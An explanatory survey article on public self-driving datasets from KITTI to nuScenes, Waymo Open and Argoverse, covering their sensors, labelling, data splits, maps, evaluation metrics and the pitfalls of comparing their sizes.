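# Public driving datasets from KITTI to nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse: scale, coverage and maps

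## What a driving dataset contains and how its size is counted

A public driving dataset is a collection of recordings from cameras and other sensors on cars, published with labels that mark the surrounding road users. Researchers train self-driving software on part of the recordings and test it on the rest. The best-known early example is KITTI, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago released in 2012. In 2019, three companies that were building self-driving cars released their own datasets: nuScenes (nuTonomy), the Waymo Open Dataset (Waymo) and Argoverse (Argo AI). *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) reviews 265 driving datasets.

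Whether the history of driving datasets is one of growth depends a good deal on what one counts. People usually say that the datasets gained more data, more cities and richer maps, and that the software came to predict traffic better and further ahead.

### From sensor data to a planned path

Most self-driving software splits driving into stages. Detection finds the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the vehicle at one moment. Tracking links detections from successive moments, so that a van keeps the same identity over time. Prediction estimates where each road user will be in the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path for the car, and a control stage converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end system uses a single neural network for all these stages. Liu and colleagues list its need for extensive training data and its low interpretability among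 its drawbacks.

Each stage uses a different part of a dataset. A detector needs raw sensor data with a labelled box around every object, and a tracker also needs to know which boxes belong to the same object. A prediction model needs only the paths of road users and usually a map, so its datasets can be much smaller. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) puts sensor datasets at several terabytes, while the first Argoverse prediction set, drawn from 320 hours of driving, is a 4.8 GB download. For planning, the useful part is the recording car's own path. Open-loop evaluation compares a planned path with the recorded one, while closed-loop evaluation lets the plan steer a simulated car and follows what happens.

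### What the cars record

Cameras capture colour and texture, which help distinguish types of object, but they measure depth poorly and perform worse in darkness, rain, fog and glare. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. It locates objects accurately, though the points become sparser with distance. Radar has a longer range and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, but it locates objects less precisely. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues) gives typical ranges of 50 to 150 m for lidar and 200 to 300 m for radar.

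A newer dataset can have fewer laser points per turn of the scanner than an older one. KITTI's single 64-beam laser scanner returned about 120,000 points per turn, while the 32-beam scanner of nuScenes, seven years later, returns about 34,000.

The sensors also have to be synchronized. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m during one turn of a lidar that spins ten times a second. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that KITTI used a magnetic switch on the rotating scanner to fire the cameras each time the scanner faced forward.

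Finally, a dataset records where the car was. KITTI used satellite positioning combined with inertial sensors, which is accurate to within 5 cm under open sky but fails where buildings block the signal. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues built a lidar map of the streets beforehand and matched each new scan against it, with errors of at most 10 cm. Software needs the car's position to separate the motion of other vehicles from the car's own and to find the right lane on a map.

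### Boxes, tracks and test sets

The standard label is the cuboid, a 3D box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. Annotators draw cuboids around the lidar points and give each object an identifier, which links its cuboids over time into a track. Most datasets do this within scenes, which are continuous recordings of about 8 to 30 seconds. The moments at which annotators have labelled the objects are called annotated frames. Hand labelling costs too much for large prediction datasets, so software produces the tracks instead, using the whole recording, including what happens after the moment being labelled.

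Makers then divide the scenes into three sets. Software learns from the training set, its developers tune it on the validation set, and the held-out test set supplies the published score. Each scene must go entirely into one set, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun therefore never put images from one KITTI sequence in both the training and test sets (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*). A geographic split is stricter, since it also keeps the test roads out of the training data. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Waymo's 150 test scenes came from a separate area, which left 798 scenes for training and 202 for validation.

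### Maps and the prediction task

An HD map records individual lanes to within centimetres or decimetres, and often includes crossings, signs and signals. The simplest way to store one is as an image. The first nuScenes map was an image of roads and pavements at ten pixels per metre. Software can use it to check whether a point lies on the road, but not to find where a lane leads.

A lane graph supplies the missing connections. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) divides every lane into segments. It describes each segment by its centreline (a chain of short straight pieces) and lists the segments that come before and after it. A segment that enters a junction might have three successors, for turning left, going straight and turning right. A program that places a car on that segment can follow these links to get three candidate paths.

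In the prediction task, a model receives the first seconds of a clip and predicts the positions that follow. The task is simple to set up because the recording already contains the answers. Chang and colleagues let models observe 2 seconds (20 positions) and predict the next 3 seconds (30 positions). In Argoverse 2, models observe 5 seconds and predict 6. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which models predict 8 seconds of a 9.1-second clip after observing about one second. A car at 36 km/h covers 30 m in 3 seconds and 80 m in 8, so an error in metres is hard to interpret without knowing the forecast horizon.

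### How the scores work

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area (or volume) that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car seen from above is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box is the same size but 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 6 m² and together cover 10 m², which gives 0.6. KITTI applies the measure to rectangles in the camera image, and its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The same offset lowers the score more for small objects. An offset of 30 cm gives 0.86 for the car but 0.33 for a pedestrian's box 60 cm square. For this reason nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres.

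Average precision builds on that decision. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and as one accepts less and less confident boxes, recall rises while precision tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, in the form that Sun and colleagues use:

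AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and the maximum smooths out dips in the curve. Suppose a street has four cars and a detector returns four boxes, which are right, right, wrong and right in descending order of confidence. It finds the first two cars at precision 1 and the third at 3/4, and misses the fourth, so AP = 100 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0) = 68.75. Any extra box on a car already detected counts as wrong. mAP is the mean AP over all classes. Benchmarks compute AP differently (Waymo has a version that also weights the heading), so AP values from different datasets are not comparable.

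Prediction scores have to allow for the fact that a car at a junction has several plausible futures. Models may therefore submit K paths, and only the best one counts. minFDE is the distance in metres between the true final position and the nearest of the K predicted ones. minADE averages the distance over the whole path:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜᵏ‖

where ŝₜ is the true position at time step t, sₜᵏ the position in the k-th guess and T the number of steps. Say that after one, two and three seconds guess A is 1, 2 and 3 m off, and guess B is 0, 0.5 and 4 m off. Then minFDE is 3 m, from A, and minADE is 1.5 m, from B. On Argoverse the same two guesses would receive a minADE of 2 m, because Chang and colleagues first pick the path with the best endpoint and then average along that one.

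The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best predicted path ends too far from the true position. If this happens for 25 of 100 cars, the miss rate is 0.25. The threshold for "too far" also differs. For Argoverse, Chang and colleagues give it as 1 m in one sentence and 2 m in the next, but their results use 2 m. Ettinger and colleagues use thresholds that increase with speed and with how far into the future the prediction is, and they set separate ones along and across the direction of travel.

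All three scores improve with extra guesses. A simple Argoverse baseline, which copies the continuation of the most similar past trajectories, has a minADE of 3.45 m with one guess and 1.71 m with six, though the method is no better. Bad guesses are not penalized, so one good path and four absurd ones score the same as five good paths. A minADE is nearly useless unless it is reported with the number of guesses (K) and the prediction horizon.

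### Why "size" misleads

nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds with labels twice a second, which makes 40,000 annotated frames and 5.6 hours. Waymo Open, as first described, has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds with labels ten times a second, so 230,000 annotated frames and 6.4 hours. Waymo has nearly six times the frames from 1.15 times the driving. Other counts spread the two further apart.

| | nuScenes | Waymo Open | Ratio |
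|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 5.6 | 6.4 | 1.15 |
| Tracked objects per scene (training and validation) | 76 | 114 | 1.5 |
| Annotated frames | 40,000 | 230,000 | 5.75 |
| 3D boxes | 1.4 million | 12 million | 8.6 |
| Area covered | 5 km² | 76 km² | 15 |

The box count is the least trustworthy measure of a dataset's size. Waymo's 12 million boxes belong to about 113,000 objects, so each object is labelled more than a hundred times on average, and about a quarter of the boxes mark traffic signs. Caesar and colleagues argue that Waymo has more annotations mostly because it labels more often. They report from a preliminary analysis that labels made 2 times per second can be interpolated to 10 or 20 per second without much harm. Their own dataset competes with Waymo's, but a simple calculation supports the claim about interpolation. If a car brakes hard, at 4 m/s², linear interpolation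 between labels half a second apart misplaces it by at most 12.5 cm.

Clip counts have a similar weakness. Argoverse 2 has fewer prediction clips than Argoverse 1 but more than twice as much driving. The 324,557 clips in Argoverse 1 last 5 seconds each and add up to 451 hours, but they come from 320 hours of driving, so some must overlap. The 250,000 clips in Argoverse 2 last 11 seconds each and do not overlap. They add up to 764 hours, which matches the published total.

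Hours of driving are also an imperfect measure of coverage, since a fleet can spend them circling the same block. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed measuring area. They widen the recording car's path by a fixed radius on each side and take the union of all the strips, so a second drive down the same street adds nothing. By this measure, Waymo covers 76 km² (40 in Phoenix and 36 in San Francisco and Mountain View), nuScenes covers 5 km², and the Argoverse 1 tracking set covers 1.6 km².

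The paper gives the radius as 75 m in one place and 150 m in another. The larger value looks right. With 75 m, 1,150 scenes could cover 76 km² only if the cars averaged about 58 km/h and no two strips overlapped, which is implausible for city driving. The radius strongly affects the absolute areas, since a kilometre of straight road yields 0.17 km² at 75 m and 0.37 km² at 150 m. It affects the comparison much less, provided that all three datasets were measured the same way.

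Motion datasets measure coverage in kilometres, but again they don't all count the same way. Ettinger and colleagues divided the ground into 25 m cells, counted those their cars had entered, and arrived at 1,750 km of roadway. Argoverse 1's 290 km is the total length of its mapped lanes, so a four-lane street counts four times. Wilson and colleagues list both numbers in the same table row, as "unique roadways".

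Published tables disagree even on simple counts, and KITTI is the worst case. Sun and colleagues list 80,000 3D boxes for it, while Caesar and colleagues list 200,000. Both numbers come from the KITTI team, whose benchmark page reports 80,256 labelled objects in 14,999 images and whose 2012 paper announced more than 200,000 3D annotations. The larger figure probably covers all the labelled sequences, and the smaller one only the images the team selected for the detection benchmark.

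Some tables list KITTI's length as 1.5 hours, while *ad-datasets*, a catalogue by Bogdoll, Schreyer and Zöllner (2022), lists it as 6. Geiger and colleagues recorded 6 hours and put about a quarter of it online. KITTI's frame count is 15,000 for the detection images or 41,000 for the 22 long sequences used to estimate the car's own motion. The common table entry "22 scenes, 15,000 frames" seems to combine the scene count of one benchmark with the frame count of the other.

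The same confusion affects the newer datasets. Bogdoll and colleagues list nuScenes as having 15 hours and 1.4 million frames. The 15 hours are the driving from which its makers chose their scenes, and the 1.4 million frames are single images from six cameras, each taking 12 images a second over a total of 20,000 seconds.

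## KITTI and the camera collections, 2012 to 2018

Before KITTI, researchers mostly compared computer vision methods on a few dozen pictures taken in a laboratory. The best-known set, Middlebury, had 38 images for stereo vision and 24 for optical flow. Stereo methods estimate depth from two cameras mounted side by side. A near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one, and the shift in pixels is called the disparity. Optical flow is the motion of each pixel from one picture to the next. Outdoor datasets were scarce. Geiger and colleagues list one set of 257 real images with known depth for 0.5% of the pixels, and another of 70 images with depth labeled by hand. The self-driving cars of the time made little use of cameras and relied on laser scanners, radar, satellite positioning and detailed maps.

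KITTI tested both tasks on road scenes, using 389 image pairs, and added visual odometry and object detection. Visual odometry means working out the car's own path from its cameras. KITTI's 22 sequences for this task cover 39.2 km, while the longest earlier outdoor set in the team's comparison covered 6.4 km. For object detection, KITTI has more than 200,000 3D labels. An older pedestrian dataset from Caltech had 350,000 labels, but they were rectangles in the image, without distance or heading. All of KITTI comes from Karlsruhe, a mid-sized German city, and the country roads and motorways around it.

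### The car and the alignment of its sensors

The recording car was a Volkswagen Passat estate with four forward-facing cameras on the roof, two greyscale and two colour, with the cameras in each pair 54 cm apart. The team used both kinds because greyscale cameras are more sensitive to light and give better contrast for matching, while colour helps to recognise objects. Behind the cameras, the 64-beam laser scanner turned ten times a second and had a range of about 120 m. Correction signals made the satellite positioning more accurate.

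A laser point can serve as a depth label only if its matching pixel is known, so the sensors' relative positions had to be known exactly. The team calibrated the cameras with checkerboards hung on the walls of its garage. Aligning the laser with the cameras was harder, and no automatic method was accurate enough. Geiger and colleagues report that they picked 50 matching points by hand, then searched for the alignment that fitted these points and also agreed best with the depth estimates of the three leading stereo methods on their own benchmark. The reference answers therefore depend slightly on the methods under test. This dependence can't have mattered much, since a rigid alignment has only six free parameters, but any bias would favour those three methods.

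The team aligned the positioning system with the laser by driving a figure of eight and comparing the path from the satellite receiver with the path computed by fitting successive laser scans together. The laser triggered the cameras but could not trigger the positioning system, so each frame uses the nearest position reading. That reading can be up to 5 milliseconds off, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 7 cm.

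### How the team made the reference answers

One turn of the laser yields too few points to cover an image. For stereo, Geiger and colleagues merged eleven successive turns, projected the points into the image and deleted by hand the regions where laser readings are unreliable, such as windows and fences. About half of the pixels ended up with a known depth, and the team left the rest blank instead of interpolating. Projecting the same points into the next image gave the optical flow. Eleven turns take about a second, so this works only where nothing moves, and the 389 pairs show static scenes. KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation* page lists a later edition, from 2015, with 200 training and 200 test scenes that contain moving objects.

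For odometry, the team used the output of the positioning system as the reference. They averaged the drift over all stretches of fixed lengths, from 5 to 400 m, because scoring only the end of each path would make an early mistake count far more than a late one. On a straight road, a heading error of one degree moves the endpoint by 7 m if it happens 400 m before the end, but by only 17 cm at 10 m. Over the short stretches, the error of the positioning system was too large, and the team switched to stretches of 100 to 800 m in October 2013, according to KITTI's *Visual Odometry / SLAM Evaluation 2012*.

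Twenty-two hired annotators drew the 3D boxes in a purpose-built program that showed the laser points next to the camera image. They also marked whether each object was visible, partly hidden, fully hidden or cut off by the image edge. In their slides, however, Geiger and colleagues credit the occlusion labels to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

### Which images went into the benchmark

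The KITTI team had to choose test frames from about 3 terabytes of recordings. Random frames would have been repetitive, with one car ahead and a row of parked ones. For stereo and optical flow, the team described each frame by its average disparity and motion in 48 blocks, grouped the frames into 400 clusters and kept the frame nearest each cluster's centre. They then removed badly lit scenes such as tunnels, which made the benchmark easier because cameras struggle in poor light.

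For object detection they used a greedy rule, meaning one that adds the best remaining image at each step and never reconsiders:

X ← X ∪ argmaxₓ [ α · noc(x) + (1/C) Σ_c H_c(X ∪ x) ]

X is the set chosen so far, noc(x) is the number of unoccluded objects in image x, C is the number of object classes and α sets the balance between the two terms. H_c is the entropy of the headings in class c, sorted into 16 directions for cars and 8 for pedestrians. For cars, the entropy is zero if they all point the same way and reaches its maximum of 4 bits if they are spread evenly across the 16 directions.

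Suppose the set holds eight cars, all driving ahead, and cars are the only class. A candidate image with three more cars driving ahead leaves the entropy at 0 and scores 3α. An image with two cars crossing from the left raises the entropy to 0.72 bits and scores 2α + 0.72, so the rule picks it whenever α is below 0.72. Repeated thousands of times, the rule produces a collection with more visible objects and more crossing traffic than ordinary driving. That is sensible for comparing detectors, but a KITTI score doesn't measure how often a detector would miss a car on an average trip.

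The score also depended on heading. A detection with a heading error of Δ scores (1 + cos Δ)/2, so a car labelled back to front scores 0 and one labelled sideways scores 0.5.

The KITTI team kept the test labels to itself. Researchers upload their results to a server, which computes the score, and they must use the same settings for every test image. The published raw recordings leave out the test sequences. Even with hidden labels, researchers can tune a method to the test set by submitting often and keeping whatever changes raise the score. According to the changelog on the KITTI website, they had to wait at least 72 hours between submissions from June 2012, and by 2016 they could submit at most three times a month.

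### Laboratory favourites on the road

In the first round, Geiger and colleagues ran ten stereo methods. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels. This limit is generous at long range. With KITTI's cameras, a wall 50 m away has a disparity of 7 or 8 pixels, so a method could place it anywhere between about 36 and 80 m and still be counted as correct.

On KITTI, the share of wrong pixels ranged from 4.7% for the best method to 33.5% for the worst, excluding pixels whose match fell outside the second picture. Average errors on Middlebury were 2 to 3%. In their slides, the team illustrated the gap with one method, guided cost-volume filtering, which had 2.7% errors on Middlebury and 46.3% on KITTI. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the error threshold for counting a pixel as wrong is 1 pixel on Middlebury and 3 on KITTI. The 46.3% also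 seems to come from a single example image, since the method's average over the KITTI test set was 20%.

Guided cost-volume filtering and a graph-cut method both ranked high on Middlebury but near the bottom on KITTI. This change in ranking is more informative than the change in error, because a harder test could raise every method's error without changing their order. Geiger and colleagues attribute the change to assumptions that hold in a laboratory but not on the road. Middlebury's objects have plenty of texture and mostly face the camera, which rewards methods that trace outlines precisely, whereas roads are slanted surfaces with little texture and cars reflect their surroundings. They also suspected that years of work on the same few Middlebury images had tuned the methods to those images, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

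Methods for the other tasks also had weaknesses. The best optical flow method got 11% of pixels wrong on average but 59% on its worst image, taken while the car was moving fast, in which parts of the picture moved by up to 176 pixels between frames. The best odometry method drifted by 2.2% of the distance travelled. Three variants of one object detector performed about equally well, and all missed the same sort of hard-to-see objects.

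### What KITTI lacked, and why it was poor for prediction

The team recorded KITTI on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, only in daylight. It planned to add night, tunnels, fog and rain later. The laser scanned the full circle around the car, but the annotators labelled only what the front camera could see, about a quarter of it. KITTI also had no map of lanes or drivable area, according to Chang and colleagues, so a model could not look up where a road led.

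All of this made prediction harder. A car overtaking from behind has no labels until it appears in front, and one that turns off loses its labels just as its path becomes interesting. *DESIRE* (Lee and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless used KITTI to test a model that accounted for road layout and other road users. The researchers had to build their own substitute for a map. They classified the pixels of each image as road, pavement, vegetation and so on, transferred these classes to the laser points, removed everything that moved and drew the result as a top-down image covering 80 by 80 m. The city and road recordings yielded about 2,500 examples, in which the model saw up to 2 seconds and predicted the next 4. The model generated 50 possible paths, ranked them by how well they suited the surroundings and refined them.

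| Model on KITTI | Information beyond the car's own past | Paths scored | Error after 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 1 | 5.62 m |
| Recurrent network | None | 1 | 3.86 m |
| Recurrent network | Scene and other road users | 1 | 4.29 m |
| DESIRE | Scene | 1 | 4.71 m |
| DESIRE | Scene and other road users | 1 | 4.45 m |
| DESIRE | Scene | Best of 5 | 2.07 m |
| DESIRE | Scene and other road users | Best of 5 | 2.06 m |

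When the model predicted five paths, adding information about other road users reduced the error of the best path by one centimetre. The plain recurrent network, which processes positions one after another, got worse with this information, and the researchers attributed that to the small dataset. They attributed the small gain to the few interactions between cars in KITTI. In drone videos of a university campus, which contain many more interactions, the same addition cut the best-of-five error by 5%.

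The explanation is plausible, but the single-path scores don't fit it. Accounting for other road users improved those scores by 5% on KITTI and by almost nothing on the drone videos. With so few examples, some of these differences may well be noise. Chang and colleagues later cited the work as showing that scene context and interaction both helped little on KITTI. For scene context, this goes beyond the evidence, because every version of the full model used it. The experiment does show that 2,500 examples were too few to settle the matter.

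### More cities, less depth

The datasets that followed KITTI mostly relied on cameras. Cameras are cheap, and labelling a picture doesn't require a calibrated laser, so several groups collected street images from far more places than KITTI had. Many of the labels were segmentation masks, which assign a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. The figures below for the newer datasets come from the comparison by Caesar and colleagues.

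| Dataset | Year | Places | Labelled frames | 3D boxes | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (detection) | 2012 | Karlsruhe | 15,000 | 80,000 | No | No |
| Cityscapes | 2016 | 50 cities | 25,000 | 0 | No | No |
| Mapillary Vistas | 2017 | Worldwide | 25,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| BDD100K | 2017 | New York, San Francisco | 100,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| ApolloScape | 2018 | 4 places in China | 144,000 | 70,000 | Yes | No |
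| H3D | 2019 | San Francisco area | 27,000 | 1.1 million | No | No |

Cityscapes covered fifty cities to KITTI's one, but only in fair weather and daylight. Vistas added night and rain, and has 152 classes to KITTI's 8. BDD100K is the largest by driving time, with 1,000 hours in 100,000 clips, nearly 180 times the 5.6 hours that nuScenes offered two years later. It has only one labelled frame per clip, so it offers a great variety of streets for training a detector but no paths for training a prediction model.

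*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) describes BDD100K and similar collections from dashcams and phones as giving up fidelity for geographic and visual diversity. The main loss was distance measurements. For example, a box 40 pixels tall in a KITTI image could contain a car 1.5 m high about 26 m away or a van 2 m high about 35 m away. Software can learn to guess the distance from the type of vehicle, but nobody can check the guess without range measurements.

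ApolloScape falls between the two kinds. It includes depth maps, but they cover only the static surroundings, so they don't give the distance to moving cars. A separate ApolloScape release with lidar had about 2 hours of driving. Chang and colleagues put ApolloScape's prediction benchmark at 155 minutes, far less than the hundreds of hours in the first Argoverse set.

H3D, from the Honda Research Institute, includes laser scans as KITTI does, but its annotators labelled objects all round the car, which filled KITTI's largest gap in labelling. Its 160 crowded scenes have about 41 boxes per frame, compared with 5 per image in KITTI's detection benchmark. The difference reflects both the wider view and the choice of busy streets. H3D lasts only 46 minutes and, like KITTI, has no map and no recordings at night or in rain.

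### New labels on old recordings

Meanwhile, the KITTI team kept adding benchmarks without recording much new driving. It added tracking and road and lane detection in 2013, filling in sparse laser depth in 2017, and segmentation in 2018. The most consequential addition may have been in July 2017, when the server began to score detections in 3D and in bird's-eye view. Until then, the official detection benchmark had scored 2D boxes in the image, even though the 3D labels were five years old.

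Two later datasets also use the KITTI name. SemanticKITTI assigns a class to every laser point in the odometry sequences, all the way around the car, so the labels are no longer limited to the front camera's view. KITTI-360 is a new recording from the suburbs of Karlsruhe, with additional side-facing fisheye cameras.

Researchers still pretrain detectors on KITTI before moving to nuScenes, use it to test how well detectors work in a different country, and submit results to its original leaderboards. Scores on the oldest benchmarks have little room to improve. On *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the best entry for cars, from a 2025 paper, has an average precision of 98.06% for 2D bounding boxes at the moderate difficulty. A method from 2017 is listed at 95.17%, and the top hundred entries are within about 3.3 points of each other.

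Odometry results look much the same. Several 2025 papers are on the leaderboard with drifts of around 0.6%, but the best result, 0.53%, dates from 2022. LOAM, a laser method published in 2014, is third with 0.55%. The 2.2% from the first round isn't comparable, because the KITTI team has since changed the lengths of the stretches over which drift is measured. The developers of the leading method also published a recalibration of KITTI's cameras that improved odometry accuracy, so some of the remaining error on the leaderboard evidently came from the 2011 calibration rather than the methods.

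## nuScenes and Waymo Open, 2019: all-round sensing, night and rain, and more labels

KITTI's labels covered only the front camera's view, and its car drove only in daylight. Two datasets released in 2019 labelled objects all round the car and included night and rain. nuTonomy, by then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, released the full nuScenes in March. Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, released Waymo Open in August. nuTonomy prioritised many kinds of sensor, object and situation, while Waymo prioritised dense laser data and a very large number of labels.

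### nuScenes: 1,000 hand-picked scenes

The nuTonomy team fitted each of two Renault Zoes, small electric cars, with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Five cameras point forwards and to the sides, each with a 70° field of view. They are angled 55° apart, so neighbouring images overlap by 15°. A rear camera with a 110° field of view completes the 360° coverage. The lidar turns 20 times a second and reaches about 70 m, while the radars reach up to 250 m. Caesar and colleagues knew of no other driving dataset with radar.

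The nuScenes cars drove in two districts of Boston and three of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They averaged 16 km/h. The team picked 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of recordings, looking for busy junctions, building sites, jaywalkers, turns, lane changes, and rare objects such as ambulances and animals. Most of the data come from junctions. Like KITTI's detection images, the scenes are busier than an average drive, so error rates measured on them don't apply to ordinary driving.

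Rain accounts for 19.4% of the annotated frames in nuScenes and night for 11.6%. Because the dataset is short, that is only about 65 minutes of rain and 39 minutes of darkness.

Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI sorted the objects in nuScenes into 23 classes, compared with 8 in KITTI. They labelled every object with at least one lidar or radar point on it and recorded attributes such as whether a pedestrian was sitting or standing. An average frame has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. Using so many classes made the number of labels per class very uneven. The most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, compared with 36 times in KITTI. The detection benchmark uses 10 of the 23 classes.

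### Matching by distance, and the nuScenes detection score

nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres because intersection over union is so hard on small objects. If a detector places a pedestrian's box, 60 cm square, 70 cm too far away, the predicted box and the true one don't overlap at all, just as if the detector had invented a pedestrian across the street. Camera detectors often make this kind of error.

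The nuScenes benchmark measures the distance along the ground between predicted and true object centres, computes average precision at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and takes the mean. A detection that places a pedestrian 70 cm from the true position is a miss at 0.5 m and a hit at the other three thresholds. It leaves out operating points where recall or precision is below 10%, because scores there are noisy.

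The matching rule partly determines which method ranks highest. Caesar and colleagues scored the same detectors under KITTI's rule and by matching centres within 2 m. Under KITTI's rule, small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles scored zero, so the camera methods could not be ranked. With centre matching, the camera detector MonoDIS was clearly ahead of the other camera methods, and it also beat both lidar detectors on bicycles.

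Centre distance has a cost too. A box with the right centre counts in full even if it is twice as long as the car or points sideways, and at the 4 m threshold it can be a whole car length off. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) makes up for this with five measures of how well the matched boxes fit:

NDS = (1/10) [ 5 mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e)) ]

The sum runs over five errors e. Translation error is the distance between centres in metres, and scale error is one minus the intersection over union after aligning the boxes' centres and headings. Orientation error is in radians, and velocity error is in metres per second. Attribute error is the share of wrong attributes. Each error is an average over the classes, using matches within 2 m, and an error of 1 or more adds nothing to the sum.

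Two detectors from 2019 show how the score works. PointPillars divides the ground into columns, summarizes the lidar points in each column and treats the result as an image from above. MonoDIS uses one camera image at a time.

| | PointPillars: error | Contribution | MonoDIS: error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.52 m | 0.48 | 0.74 m | 0.26 |
| Scale | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
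| Orientation | 0.50 rad | 0.50 | 0.55 rad | 0.45 |
| Velocity | 0.32 m/s | 0.68 | 1.55 m/s | 0 |
| Attribute | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sum | | 3.00 | | 2.32 |

PointPillars has an mAP of 30.5%, so its NDS is (5 × 0.305 + 3.00)/10, or 45.3%. MonoDIS has almost the same mAP, 30.4%, but an NDS of 38.4%. Velocity accounts for 6.8 points of that gap, and the other differences roughly cancel out. MonoDIS works from a single image, which contains no motion, so its low velocity score is due more to the input than to the detector.

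The tie in mAP also hides large differences between classes. PointPillars was much better on cars (68.4 against 47.8) and pedestrians (59.7 against 37.0), and MonoDIS on traffic cones (48.7 against 30.8) and bicycles (24.5 against 1.1). Bicycles are thin and return few laser points. Because mAP weights every class equally, MonoDIS's higher scores on bicycles and cones made up for many missed cars.

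The weights in NDS are a convention, under which a position error of one metre, a velocity error of one metre per second and an orientation error of one radian (57°) all lower the score equally. A detector with an mAP of only 10% but flawless boxes would score 55%, well above PointPillars. The benchmark's one safeguard against this is to set all five errors to 1 for any class in which a detector finds fewer than 10% of the objects.

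### What more data and more laser turns did for detectors

Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, and two camera detectors on increasing amounts of nuScenes data. With about as much data as KITTI contains, PointPillars did no better than SSD+3D, one of the camera detectors, so a researcher with only that much data could have concluded that lidar added nothing. With more data, PointPillars did clearly better than SSD+3D.

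The team inferred from this that complex methods show their full potential only on larger and more varied training sets. One change in the ranking of three detectors is weak evidence for a general rule, and the team had trained PointPillars for only a sixth of the usual number of passes to save time. The change is still a good reason to distrust rankings from small datasets.

The benchmark lets a detector use the last half second of sensor data, which is ten turns of the lidar. In another experiment, the team gave PointPillars one, five or ten turns, corrected the older points for the car's own motion and tagged every point with its age.

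| Lidar turns | mAP | Velocity error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 1.21 m/s | 31.8% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 0.34 m/s | 42.9% |
| 10 | 28.8% | 0.30 m/s | 44.8% |

Most of the benefit came with the first five turns. Over ten turns, the points on a car moving at 36 km/h form a trail about 4.5 m long, and the age tags let the network estimate the car's speed from that trail. Velocity accounts for 7 of the 13 points that NDS gained. This required no extra labels, because the release already included the eight or nine turns between annotated frames.

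Pretraining on KITTI helped much less, raising mAP from 27.6 to 28.8 and NDS from 44.2 to 44.8 compared with starting from random weights. Caesar and colleagues suggest that KITTI resembles nuScenes but is too small. However, pretraining a network to classify ImageNet's ordinary photographs raised mAP to 28.9, so the small gain from KITTI probably isn't specific to driving.

### Waymo Open: five lidars and four classes

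Waymo's cars carried five lidars. The one on the roof scans from 17.6° below the horizontal to 2.4° above it. If it sits 2 m up, its beams miss the ground within about 6 m of the car, so four short-range lidars, whose beams can point straight down, cover the area close to the car. Waymo limited the published data to 75 m for the roof lidar and 20 m for the others. Together they return about 177,000 points per frame, compared with 34,000 for nuScenes.

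The recordings include the first two echoes of each laser pulse and their elongation, a measure of how much the pulse was stretched. Sun and colleagues found that a weak echo with high elongation usually comes from dust, fog or rain rather than a solid object. The five cameras face the front and sides and cover about 230°, so only the lidar covers the area behind the car.

Waymo recorded in San Francisco and in the more suburban Phoenix and Mountain View. Of the 1,000 training and validation scenes, 102 were recorded at night (about 34 minutes in all) and 92 at dawn. According to The Robot Report, the first release also included rain.

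Annotators labelled four classes with 12 million 3D boxes, including 6.1 million for vehicles, 3.2 million for signs and 2.8 million for pedestrians. Only 67,000 boxes, from 620 tracks, are for cyclists. Labels end 75 m from the car, so a detector trained on them learns little about oncoming traffic further away. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 50 km/h, would close a 75 m gap in 2.7 seconds.

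The benchmark keeps intersection over union, with thresholds of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a threshold of 0.7 allows an offset of about 70 cm lengthwise or 35 cm sideways if the predicted box is otherwise correct. The benchmark reports scores at two levels of difficulty. Level 1 contains objects with more than five laser points that annotators did not mark as hard, and Level 2 adds all other objects with at least one point.

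Waymo's main score, APH, is average precision with each correct detection weighted by the accuracy of its heading. As on KITTI, a box 90° off counts half and a reversed box counts nothing. (The formula printed in the paper reverses these weights, evidently by mistake.) But KITTI uses a cosine, which penalizes small errors less, so a box 10° off keeps 99% of its value on KITTI and 94% on Waymo.

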